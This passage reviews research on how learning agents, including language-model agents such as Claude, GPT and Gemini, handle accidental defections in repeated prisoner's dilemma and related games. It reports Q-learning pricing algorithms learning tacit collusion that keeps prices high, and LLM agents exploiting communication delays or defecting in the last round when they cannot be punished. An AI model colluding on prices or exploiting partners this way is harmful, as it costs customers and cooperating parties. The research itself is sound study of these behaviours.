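Before most of this work, *Reinforcement Learning Produces Dominant Strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) directly tested what training with errors achieves. The paper uses "reinforcement learning" broadly, to include evolutionary algorithms. In its standard procedure, 40 candidate strategies play against a library of opponents, the best 10 survive, and altered versions of the survivors fill the remaining places. This repeats for 500 generations.

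Some candidates were lookup tables that chose a move from the opponent's first two moves and both players' last two. Others were small neural networks or *finite state machines*, which switch between a fixed number of internal states depending on what the opponent does. Harper and colleagues trained some strategies without errors and others with a 5% chance that any move would flip. They entered both groups in two tournaments of 176 strategies, one without errors and one with the 5% flips. Each tournament ran 50,000 times, with 200-round matches and payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

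| Strategy | Trained with errors? | Points per round without errors (rank) | Points per round with 5% errors (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | No | 2.912 (7th) | 2.410 (4th) |
| Neural network | Yes | 2.864 (11th) | 2.534 (2nd) |
| State machine, 16 states | No | 2.952 (3rd) | 2.375 (10th) |
| State machine, 16 states | Yes | 2.919 (5th) | 2.515 (3rd) |
| Lookup table | No | 2.955 (1st) | outside the top 15 |
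| DBS (not trained) | – | 2.857 (12th) | 2.573 (1st) |

Training with errors lowered the state machine's score by 0.033 points a round in the error-free tournament and raised it by 0.140 in the noisy one. It reduced the network's score by 0.048 in the first and raised it by 0.124 in the second. A designer choosing between the two state machines should prefer the one trained with errors if the chance of a noisy environment is above about 19%. For the networks, the threshold is about 28%.

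The strategies trained with errors seem to have learned restraint. In the noisy tournament, the neural network trained without errors outscored 138 opponents on average, while the one trained with errors outscored 75 but earned more points. A player usually outscores its opponent by defecting more often, and a policy that answers accidents with long punishments will win many matches but score low. For example, a strategy that plays tit-for-tat until its opponent defects twice in a row, and then defects forever, outscored 155 opponents and earned 2.383.

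Training with errors did not help every design equally. Harper and colleagues trained a probabilistic version of the lookup table for noisy conditions, but it came only 11th in the noisy tournament. They suggest that two rounds of history are too few when errors are common, because the same moves could be probing defections, apologies or retaliations. The neural networks had running totals of both players' moves, and a state machine can keep information from earlier rounds in its state.

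A tournament without errors can hide this weakness. Another trained strategy, which uses only the last round, came 10th in the error-free tournament. It cooperates 100% of the time after mutual cooperation, 52% after being exploited, 12% after mutual defection, and 0% after exploiting its partner. By the same calculation as for the LOLA and POLA policies, two copies would cooperate in about 49% of their moves at ε = 1% and 36% at ε = 5%. When one copy defects by mistake, it keeps defecting for as long as the other continues to cooperate.

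These results are limited evidence about learners in general. The strategies mostly faced tournament opponents they had trained against, and the best settings depend on that pool. They also stopped learning before the tournaments began, so they never had to learn from a partner that was learning from them. Even DBS, with its default settings, did not win at a 1% error rate, although it did well at that rate against a different set of opponents in Hutter's comparison.

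### When agents learn to punish everything

Learners can also go wrong with separate penalties, because imposing a penalty can itself become a source of reward. Punishing lowers the punisher's own reward, so learners tend to leave it to others. Some designers therefore add a *pseudo-reward*, an extra reward for punishing that does not come from the game.

*Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games* compares several such methods. One of them, CNM, gives agents a pseudo-reward for punishments that follow the group's consensus about what deserves punishment. In the game Coins, both CNM agents came to punish every action, since agents rewarded for agreeing can agree perfectly by punishing everything. They optimized the pseudo-reward, but their total return was very low and neither learned to collect coins. Another method rewards an agent for punishing its partner when it has correctly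 predicted the partner's action. It did worse than learners without pseudo-rewards in three of the four games.

The CNM result comes from a paper on a competing method, where CNM was a baseline in a two-player game. CNM was designed to produce a division of labour in groups, and when only two players form a consensus, there is no one else to correct them. The result is therefore good evidence that rewarding enforcement can fail this way, but weak evidence of how often it does.

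The competing method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), gives no reward for punishing. It works as follows:

1. Each agent trains a network to predict which of its partner's actions would hurt the agent most. The network gives each possible action a score, and the scores add up to 1. The training also rewards spreading the scores out.
2. The agent stops training this network before it learns how to play.
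3. During play, the agent treats an action as a defection if its score is above chance, that is, above 1 divided by the number of possible actions.
4. It fines a defector in proportion to the action's score divided by the highest score. The worst action gets the full fine.
5. It tracks how often its partner defects over successive periods. If defections do not fall from one period to the next, it counts the punishment as ineffective and punishes less often in future.

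The threshold in step 3 is likely to cause misfires because it is relative. Suppose the partner can move in four directions or stand still, and no coin is near. None of these five actions matters, so each should score exactly 0.20. If a small estimation error gives one of them the highest score, 0.204, the agent fines its partner the full amount for that harmless step. The rule always treats at least one action as harmful unless all the scores are exactly equal. The experiments did not test this case, but it follows from the formula.

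The experiments include no noise in actions or observations. The closest thing to a test of misjudgement is one in which the researchers replaced the trained network with an untrained one, so that penalties bore no relation to harm:

| Total reward from the game | Coins | Snowdrift | Stag hunt | Foraging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APC | 24.6 | 119.6 | 19.0 | 439 |
| APC with an untrained judge | 0.01 | 31.8 | 0.01 | 61 |
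| APC that never punishes less often | 24.6 | 119.5 | 19.0 | 439 |

Punishment without accurate judgement was useless, but the test does not show what happens when the judge is right 90% or 95% of the time. The totals count only points from the game, not fines or the charge for imposing them, so they would not reflect misfires that took points from agents without changing how they played.

The public goods game that the researchers analyze can be used to estimate how much error punishment tolerates. Five players each decide whether to put 1 point into a pool that is tripled and shared equally. Without punishment, contributing costs a player a net 0.4 points. The researchers show that agents learn to contribute if each of the four others fines non-contributors more than 0.1, assuming that contributors are never fined. If contributors are fined with probability *f* and defectors with probability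 *d*, the fine has to exceed 0.1/(*d* − *f*), the same correction as in Section 3. At the fine of 0.7 used in the experiments, punishment still deters defection as long as *d* − *f* is above 1/7, so it would work even if agents were very poor at telling defectors from contributors.

Misfires would still lower earnings considerably. Full cooperation earns each player 2 points a round. If players wrongly fined contributors 5% of the time, each would lose 0.14 points in fines and spend another 0.14 fining others, which together make up 14% of its earnings.

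The adjustment in step 5 would limit this loss. An honest partner that errs at a constant rate cannot defect less often in response to fines, so the agent learns that fines don't work and gradually stops imposing them. The same happens with a partner that defects in every round regardless of fines. After ten periods, the probability that APC punishes it falls to 1/9. This avoids wasting points on opponents that won't change, as the researchers say, but it also means that a defector that holds out for ten periods will then face little punishment. The adjustment made almost no difference when APC agents played each other, since they had learned to cooperate and rarely had reason to punish each other.

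### Charging punishers for their mistakes

A designer can penalize unjust punishment instead of making agents stop punishing when it doesn't work. In *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) gave each of five learning agents a public reputation score. An agent gained 1 point for cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma and 2 for punishing a defector, and lost 1 for defecting and 3 for punishing a cooperator. In some versions, agents chose their partners, and those with reputations others liked played more often.

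Punishing took 3 points from the target and 10 from the punisher. If the target had actually defected, the punisher got back either 7 points, for a net loss of 3, or 12, for a net gain of 2, depending on the version.

Agents learned to cooperate more when they could punish their own partners, and more still when they could also choose partners by reputation. Punishment by uninvolved third parties produced more cooperation than this direct punishment, and combining the two produced the most cooperation in the least time. Direct punishment alone gave the highest total reward, perhaps because agents punished less.

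The penalties for unjust punishment determine how sure an agent must be that its target defected before it gains from punishing. If *p* is the probability that the target really defected, an agent that cares only about its reputation gains on average when 2*p* > 3(1 − *p*), or *p* above 60%. An agent that cares only about points needs 2*p* > 10(1 − *p*) in the more generous version, or *p* above 83%. In Section 3's example, an observed defection is real only 16% of the time, so neither agent would punish after a single observation. Reputation losses of this size would prevent nearly all misfires in that setting, but also nearly all deterrence.

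Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents did not face that problem, because they saw exactly what the players they judged had done. The simulation also assumes that reputations are complete and honest. In a system with faulty records, a punisher that acted on a false record would lose 3 points of reputation if the scorekeeper had the correct record, but gain 2 if the scorekeeper used the same false one.

Even so, the training itself produced misfires. Learners of this type sometimes act at random to explore, and Dasgupta and Musolesi never let the share of random actions fall below 20% for punishment decisions. If the random choice is equally likely to be either option, an agent that has learned to punish only defectors will still punish about 10% of cooperators. For prisoner's dilemma decisions, the minimum was 1%, so a committed cooperator would defect about 0.5% of the time. In a population that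 had learned to cooperate and to punish only defectors, about 96% of punishments would therefore fall on cooperators. Each would take 10 points from the punisher and 3 from its target, and lower the punisher's reputation by 3. A cooperative agent would still gain reputation overall, since it earns almost 1 for each round it plays and loses about 0.3 per punishment decision.

### Pricing algorithms that cannot see each other

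The learners considered so far observe their partners' moves. In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) studied algorithms that each set a firm's output but see only the market price. They adapted the market from Green and Porter's cartel model.

The algorithms use *Q-learning*. Each keeps a table of estimates of the total profit that will follow each possible action in each situation, which here is a recent price. After each period, the algorithm moves the estimate it just used a little towards the profit it received plus the estimated value of the new situation. It usually chooses the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another at random.

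Given enough time to learn, the algorithms kept prices above the competitive level, although nobody had instructed them to collude and they could not communicate. A low price set off a price war, whether a rival had overproduced or demand had fallen. The wars were harshest at the start and then faded, whereas punishment lasts forever under grim trigger and for a fixed number of periods in Green and Porter's model. When no firm has deviated, a price war is a misfire. The firms lose part of their profit from collusion, and their customers pay less until the war ends.

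Some economists doubt that such price cuts are punishments. A Q-learning algorithm stores a value estimate for every combination of situation and action, but it updates an estimate only when it takes that action in that situation. In the prisoner's dilemma, this can produce cooperation without any threat. Suppose that two algorithms keep no memory of past play and that, after a period of mutual defection, each estimates defection at 1 point a round. Both then try cooperating in the same round, and each earns 3. If they have almost stopped exploring, they will go on cooperating, because neither tries defection again to find out that it would now earn 5. Neither could punish the other, since neither has a record of what the other did.

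In *Q-learning agents in a Cournot oligopoly model* (Waltman and Kaymak, 2008), Q-learning firms tended to collude even without a mechanism for punishment. Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, simulated battery operators that bought and sold stored power and saw only market prices and their own payoffs. They argue that such apparent collusion can come from too little exploration and does not require sophisticated algorithms.

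On this view, a price war could also be an artefact of outdated estimates. Once prices are stable and exploration has nearly stopped, the algorithms rarely encounter very low prices, so their table entries for those prices may date from early in training, when rivals behaved differently. When a fall in demand pushes the price down, the algorithms may expand output because of these old estimates, not because doing so deters anyone.

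One can test whether a price war is a mistake by checking whether the algorithm would earn more against its current rival if it ignored the low price. If it would, further learning should remove the price war. If it would earn less, the response helps to sustain the high prices, whatever process produced it. The firm's customers and rivals face the same low prices either way, but a designer who wants fewer misfires would need more exploration in the first case and a more informative signal in the second.

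### When noise helps learners cooperate

Errors during learning can increase cooperation. In *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, Barfuss and Meylahn (2023) studied pairs of learners that play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and remember only the previous round. Random fluctuations in the learning process roughly doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80%. Learners also cooperated more when they weighted future rewards heavily, learned slowly and explored little.

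The fluctuations arise because a learner estimates the value of each action from a limited number of experiences. With exact average values, two learners could settle into mutual defection and have no reason to leave, because cooperating alone yields 0 instead of 1. With estimates, a run of unusual experiences can make cooperation look better for a while. If both learners try it at about the same time, they learn that mutual cooperation yields 3 each.

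This does not conflict with the damage that slips do in the earlier sections, because the noise is of a different kind. The helpful fluctuations are in the learners' estimates. Exploration reverses actual moves, as slips do, and it had to be rare for cooperation to be common. Slow learning and rare exploration also make training long, and Barfuss and Meylahn describe a trade-off between how likely the learners are to cooperate and how soon they do so. A designer could allow the fluctuations during training and remove them afterwards, but the agents would meet real slips and misreadings after training with few of them.

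## Do language-model agents recover from an accidental defection?

A language-model agent is a program in which a model such as ChatGPT or Claude decides what to do. Unlike the agents in earlier sections, it usually has no written rule for punishing and no training in the game. It reads a description of the game and a record of past moves, then writes its next move. Its response to a defection can therefore depend on the model, the wording of its instructions and how much of the record it sees.

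Researchers have tested language-model agents in two ways. Some ask a model to write a complete strategy before the match, then run it as a program and reverse some of its moves at random. This measures how much errors lower scores, but the published results are averages over many matches. Others let the model choose every move and record its response to each defection, but don't add random errors. The results suggest that many models seldom forgive a defection, and that errors can greatly lower the scores of even cooperative strategies.

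### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for each of three types of prompt. ChatGPT-4o turned them all into Python programs, which played each other in matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of flipping, so at least one of the two players made an implementation error in about one round in five.

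The default prompt described the game directly. The refine prompt also told the model to criticize and rewrite its strategy. The prose prompt described a real-world situation with the same incentives, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, without using game theory terms.

Cooperative strategies generally opened with cooperation and then played something close to tit-for-tat. The table shows their average payoff per round when they played each other, with three simple rules for comparison:

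| Players | No errors | 10% of moves flipped |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, default prompt | 3.00 | 2.62 |
| ChatGPT-4o, refine prompt | 2.99 | 2.61 |
| ChatGPT-4o, prose prompt | 2.82 | 2.74 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, default prompt | 2.99 | 2.07 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, refine prompt | 2.86 | 2.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prose prompt | 2.64 | 2.51 |
| Two unconditional cooperators | 3.00 | 2.89 |
| Two generous tit-for-tat players (*g* = 1/3) | 3.00 | 2.74 |
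| Two tit-for-tat players | 3.00 | 2.25 |

Two players that never retaliate lose 0.11 points a round from flipped moves alone. Claude's default strategies lost 0.92, so about 0.8 points of their loss came from how they responded to the flips. ChatGPT-4o's default strategies lost about 0.27 points this way. Claude's default and refined strategies earned less than tit-for-tat players would have, which suggests that some of them punished for longer than one round.

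Willis and colleagues infer that about half of all rounds in these matches ended in mutual defection. The average would be roughly 2.1 whether half of the pairs stopped cooperating early and never resumed or all of them moved in and out of cooperation throughout the match, so it doesn't show which happened.

One possible cause is that Claude's strategies often compared their own running total with their opponent's, as Willis and colleagues noticed. Suppose two players always mean to cooperate. Each round has an 18% chance that exactly one of them slips, which shifts the difference between their totals by 5 points. After 100 rounds, their totals typically differ by about 21 points by chance. A strategy that defects when it falls far enough behind would then punish a partner that had only been luckier. Willis and colleagues did not test this explanation.

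Claude's prose strategies lost only 0.13 points to errors, and Willis and colleagues suggest that a realistic scenario helped the model allow for accidents. The scenario also made the strategies less cooperative, since they earned only 2.64 points without errors. But with the same errors under every prompt, they earned 0.44 points a round more than strategies from the default prompt.

### Which strategies take over

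Willis and colleagues also simulated how successful strategies spread through populations of 12 agents, each with an aggressive, cooperative or neutral attitude. For every match, an agent draws one of the 25 strategies written for its attitude. After all the agents have played each other, a randomly chosen agent becomes a copy of another, with higher earners more likely to be copied. This repeats until all 12 agents have the same attitude. If attitudes made no difference to earnings, aggressive agents would take over in 33% of runs that start with four agents of each attitude, and in 67% of runs that start with eight aggressive agents and two of each other kind.

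Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) applied the method to four newer models and increased the number of runs per condition from 100 to 500. The table gives the share of runs that ended with only aggressive agents, using the default prompt:

| Model that wrote the strategies | Balanced start, no errors | Balanced start, 10% errors | Aggressive majority, no errors | Aggressive majority, 10% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
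| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2% | 24% | 12% | 60% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2% | 14% | 22% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2% | 20% | 24% | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14% | 31% | 36% | 63% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (original study) | 4% | 15% | 36% | 41% |
| ChatGPT-4o (original study) | 14% | 16% | 66% | 59% |
| *If attitudes made no difference* | *33%* | *33%* | *67%* | *67%* |

Errors made aggressive takeovers much more common for all four newer models. They removed most of the disadvantage of aggressive strategies but did not give them an advantage, since aggression won no more often in these cases than its starting share of the population would predict. Results were worse with some other prompts. In runs with errors that began with an aggressive majority, strategies by Gemini 2.5 Flash ended in aggression 77% of the time with the prose prompt and 73% with the refine prompt, and those by Gemini 3.1 Pro did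 so 70% of the time with the prose prompt.

These percentages describe only which attitude was left at the end of a run, and nobody observed the retaliation that may have led to it. Willis and colleagues suggest that errors hide aggression, because a partner can no longer be sure that a defection was deliberate and may not retaliate. Alternatively, cooperative agents may punish each other's accidents and so lose the high payoffs that had kept them ahead.

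The payoffs in the original study mostly support the second explanation. With the default prompt, errors raised the payoff of Claude's aggressive strategies against cooperative ones only from 1.42 to 1.45 points a round, so they barely helped the aggressors exploit cooperators. Errors also lowered the payoff of cooperative strategies playing each other from 2.99 to 2.07. ChatGPT-4o's default strategies show the same pattern, as the aggressors gained 0.08 and the cooperators lost 0.38. Masking may have mattered more for Claude's prose strategies, where the aggressors gained 0.18 and the cooperators lost 0.13.

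For the newer models, Zúñiga Bolívar gives payoffs only for matches without errors, so the published tables can't be used for the same check. But the code and strategies are public, so anyone could replay the matches and measure how long each exchange of defections lasts.

The comparison between model generations depends on the measure. Zúñiga Bolívar looks at how much errors reduce the share of runs won by cooperative agents, and finds an average drop of 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 13 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a difference that is not statistically significant. This measure also doesn't distinguish runs lost to neutral agents, which behave much like cooperative ones, from runs lost to aggressive agents. Averaged over the three prompts with a balanced start, errors raised the share won by aggressive agents by 17 points for the newer Claude and 12 for the older one. The original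 study had only 100 runs per condition, so this difference is not reliable either, but it gives no reason to think that newer models write strategies that cope better with errors.

The extension as a whole also calls for some caution. It has a single author, who published a correction after finding that two sets of strategies by Gemini 3.1 Pro contained 21 and 7 strategies instead of 75. The corrected version regenerates both sets, and the results for Claude and GPT did not change. Each provider's own model also translated its strategies into code, so differences between models may partly come from how well the strategies were programmed. Running the simulation 500 times reduces the role of luck in which agents get copied, but all 500 runs use the same 75 strategies. If a model wrote a new set, the figures could shift by more than the stated error.

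### How models answer one defection

Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, had 25 models choose their own moves in 38 games, with the full history in view. Most matches lasted ten rounds, and the models knew this. Opponents included scripted players such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and constant defectors. For the games that involve cooperation, including four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, Affonso calculated how often each model cooperated after its opponent had just cooperated and after it had just defected:

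| Model | After opponent cooperated | After opponent defected |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92.8% | 4.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.7% | 4.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 83.6% | 0.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 72.2% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.8% | 0.4% |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 14.3% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 10.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2.1% | 1.0% |

Affonso describes the Claude models as close to tit-for-tat, with enough forgiveness to avoid permanent mutual defection after one offence. But if two such players took turns defecting after an accident, as tit-for-tat players do, a forgiveness rate of 4.5% means it would take about 22 rounds on average before one of them cooperated instead of retaliating. That is more than twice the length of these matches.

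The cooperation rates after a defection also pool different situations, including many rounds against constant defectors, where defecting is the best response. Tit-for-two-tats forgives every isolated defection, but in a ten-round match against a constant defector it would cooperate in only one of the nine rounds that follow a defection, or 11%. An agent with a low pooled rate may therefore still sometimes forgive a first defection.

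At most nine moves in a ten-round match can follow a defection, which limits how often a model can have cooperated right after the first one. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated after 4.5% of defections, so it can have done this in at most 9 × 4.5%, or about 40%, of the matches that contained a defection. The limit for Gemini 3 Flash is about 3%. People in the experiment of Section 5 cooperated after a partner's first defection 42% of the time when errors were impossible, and more often when errors were possible and cooperation paid well. Claude Opus 4.6 might come close to 42%, but Gemini 3 Flash clearly does not.

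These rates don't show whether a model returns to cooperation after punishing. Affonso compares the Gemini 3 models to grim trigger, but tit-for-tat also cooperates 0% of the time right after a defection. The two rules differ only once the offender has gone back to cooperating, when tit-for-tat resumes cooperation and grim trigger does not. Telling them apart would require the rate at which a model cooperates with a partner that defected earlier in the match and has since cooperated. The rate after an opponent's cooperation isn't enough, because it also includes the rounds before anyone has defected.

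GPT-5 Nano cooperated in fewer than 3% of its moves in every round, whatever its opponent did, so an accidental defection makes little difference to its play. LLaMA 3.3 70B cooperated more often after a defection than after cooperation, so it would neither punish an accident consistently nor reward a partner for cooperating again.

Affonso found that cooperation rates differed widely between versions of the same provider's models. The rate for OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while Google's rose from 8.3% with Gemini 2.0 Flash to 56.8% with Gemini 3 Flash. An operator who has tested how one version responds to defection would need to test again after an upgrade.

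All the defections in these games were deliberate or scripted, and nothing in the rules gave a model reason to suspect an accident. People became more lenient when they knew that errors were possible, and models might too. The estimates for the newest models are also imprecise because each played only one match per combination of game and scripted opponent. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time up to round 9 but never in round 10, when nobody could punish it any more. This planned defection lowers its measured rate of cooperation after cooperation but isn't evidence of how it handles mistakes.

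### How a model misreads retaliation

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026) examined what a model writes while it is deciding. The model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a medium-sized open model that reasons at length before it answers. It played 250 games of 30 rounds against five scripted opponents, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The prompt told the model that there was a 70% chance of another round and showed it at most the last ten rounds.

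After each sentence of the model's reasoning, Tirapongprasert and colleagues put two multiple-choice questions to it, about which type of opponent it was facing and whether it would cooperate or defect. They recorded the probability that the model gave to each answer. This let them compare the probability of the best move before and after reasoning:

| Scripted opponent | Probability of the best move before reasoning | After reasoning |
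|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 27% | 83% |
| Always defects | 34% | 94% |
| Random | 32% | 87% |
| Grim trigger | 41% | 88% |
| Tit-for-tat | 71% | 35% |

Reasoning helped against every opponent except tit-for-tat, against which the best move is to cooperate. In 94.6% of the cases where the model's reasoning ended with the wrong idea about a tit-for-tat opponent, it had reached the right one earlier in the same passage and then dropped it. Over the match, the average probability that the model gave to tit-for-tat fell from 56% in the first ten rounds to 43% in the last ten, while its probability of defecting rose from 55% to 73%.

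The exchange begins when the model defects and the scripted opponent defects in response. In one game that Tirapongprasert and colleagues describe, the model briefly considered in round 17 that its opponent might be playing tit-for-tat. It then considered instead that the opponent was trying to punish and exploit it, and defected. As in Section 1, nothing marked the opponent's defection as punishment. The model could see its own earlier defections but did not connect them to the opponent's.

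The short record makes this harder. Once the model can see only ten rounds of mutual defection, tit-for-tat, a triggered grim trigger and a constant defector have all produced the same history, so reasoning alone cannot distinguish them. A player could find out by cooperating for two rounds, since tit-for-tat would cooperate in the second. With a 70% chance of each further round, the attempt loses about 1.7 points on average if the opponent never cooperates again. If the opponent plays tit-for-tat, returning to cooperation gains about 3.7 points. The attempt is therefore worthwhile if the chance of tit-for-tat is above about 32%. In the last ten rounds the model's average estimate was above that level, but the average combines games in which the model recognized tit-for-tat with games in which it was almost sure the opponent was using another strategy.

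Tirapongprasert and colleagues also found that expressions of doubt became rarer as a game went on, whether or not the model was right, so a mistaken view of the partner became harder to correct. An accidental defection by either side could start the same process, but this experiment did not include any, and its opponents never adapted. Larger models may also reason better. The finding does match an observation that language models choosing single moves can fail to notice an opponent copying them, which Willis and colleagues cite as their reason for asking for whole strategies.

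### Late replies and reversed moves

Agents on different servers may learn of each other's moves only after a delay. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays*, Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata (2026) had pairs of agents play a 60-second prisoner's dilemma in which each agent could change its move every second. A change took effect, and became visible to the other agent, only after a fixed delay. The agents knew the length of the delay and aimed only to maximize their own reward. Both agents in a pair used the same model, either GPT-5-mini or Claude Sonnet 4, and the researchers ran ten trials for each length of delay.

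Both models cooperated most when there was no delay. Mutual cooperation fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20. The share of time in which one agent exploited the other rose and then partly fell back over the same delays. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the drop in cooperation to the incentive to defect when retaliation comes late. In one trial, an agent took the lack of an immediate response to its defection as a sign that its partner was patient and willing to keep cooperating, so it defected again. The researchers argue that at very long delays, replies take so long that chains of exploitation and counter-exploitation become less common.

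The agents chose these defections, so the experiment doesn't show how models respond to accidents. It does show how a delay can separate retaliation from the defection that provoked it. With a 5-second delay, a defection takes effect 5 seconds after the agent decides on it, and the partner's reply takes effect 5 seconds after that. Nishimoto and colleagues report that their agents often returned to cooperation shortly after defecting, partly because the prompt gave them an agreeable personality. Retaliation could therefore arrive when the offender was cooperating again, and look like a new offence.

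The recovery at long delays may be partly due to the experiment's design. With a 20-second delay, the reply to a defection takes effect 40 seconds after the original decision. Matches last 60 seconds, which leaves barely enough time for a second reply, so a chain of retaliation has little chance to develop. One might still develop more slowly in a longer match. The agents also saw only the last 15 seconds of changes, so when a reply arrived 20 seconds after the defection that caused it, the start of that defection was no longer visible.

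In *Be Careful Who You Trust*, Liu, Dalton and colleagues (2026) tested how models react when others' reported actions are wrong. Groups of agents played a *stag hunt*, in which each player chooses between a joint project (Stag) and a safe alternative (Hare). Hare always pays 2, while Stag pays 4 if enough players choose it and 0 otherwise. The agents moved in sequence and saw the reports from earlier players. For some agents, the program reversed the chosen action every time and had the same model write a justification for the reversed choice. The others did not know which agents these were.

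The reversal changed both the report and the action that counted for payoffs, so the rest of the group saw what actually happened but got a false explanation of it. In the terms of Section 1, this is closer to an implementation error than to a perception error, though it affects the same agents in every round.

In groups of five that needed three Stag players, the hunt succeeded 97% of the time with one affected agent and 12% with four. The program's reversal of choices directly caused most of this drop. When it reverses four of five choices, a group that unanimously chooses Stag ends up with only one Stag player. If the original choices had counted, the hunt would have succeeded in 78% of cases even with four affected agents. The unaffected agents also became less willing to choose Stag as fewer agents reported it. Liu and colleagues estimate that an agent was about 50 percentage points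 less likely to choose Stag after a record in which nobody reported it than after one in which everybody did.

When 80% of agents were affected, the others' willingness to keep cooperating earned them an average of 1.4 points a turn, less than the 2 they could have had by always choosing Hare. The prompt may have contributed to this willingness, since it gave the agents the goal of helping the group coordinate on the best outcome and told them to consider whether they trusted the others' reports. A switch to Hare is also hard to interpret as a sanction, because it may make the hunt fail for everyone else but is also the sensible choice for an agent that expects failure. The games lasted at most four rounds, which leaves little time for retaliation or recovery.

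In all of these experiments, an agent could respond to an apparent defection only by withdrawing its cooperation. The experiments don't show whether language models would impose fines more carefully, or how the models would react to being fined by mistake.

### How much the wording matters

The strategies that Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote for Willis and colleagues earned 2.07 or 2.51 with the same errors, depending on whether the prompt described a game or a real-world situation. Small changes can have large effects even without errors. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) ran 10,000 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas between copies of the same model. They multiplied all the payoffs by constants from 0.01 to 1,000. This leaves the incentives unchanged, like stating prices in cents instead of dollars.

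| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

The language of the prompt also mattered, and instructions about character sometimes had the opposite of their intended effect. Grok and Qwen cooperated more at every scale when told they were selfish than when told they were cooperative, and all five models did so at the two smallest scales. Telling an agent to be forgiving may therefore not make it forgiving.

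These results make it risky to call a model forgiving or unforgiving based on one prompt. Affonso presented payoffs as points to gain, while Han and colleagues presented them as penalties to minimize. Tirapongprasert and colleagues showed the last ten rounds, Nishimoto and colleagues the last 15 seconds, and Affonso the whole match. Any of these choices could explain a difference between models tested in different studies. The amount of history shown probably matters most for recovery, because an agent that can't see how an exchange began can't tell whether it is being punished or attacked.

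Han and colleagues also found that a model's next move generally depended more on its own last move than on its partner's. This could limit retaliation, since a partner's accidental defection would have less influence. It could also lead a model that defected by accident to keep defecting. The experiment can't show which effect is larger, because it had no random errors and gave each agent a fixed character, which by itself makes successive moves alike.

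The software around a model can also produce accidental defections. Han and colleagues had models answer in free text, which a program converted into a move. If the program could not interpret an answer, it asked again up to twice, and after a third failure it recorded a defection. The researchers kept the rate of such cases to at most 2% in each collection run. The partner sees only the recorded defection. An agent with an ε of 2% from this source alone would make one accidental defection in 50 rounds on average. If its software didn't report the failure, the agent would have no way of knowing that a recorded defection had caused its partner's retaliation.
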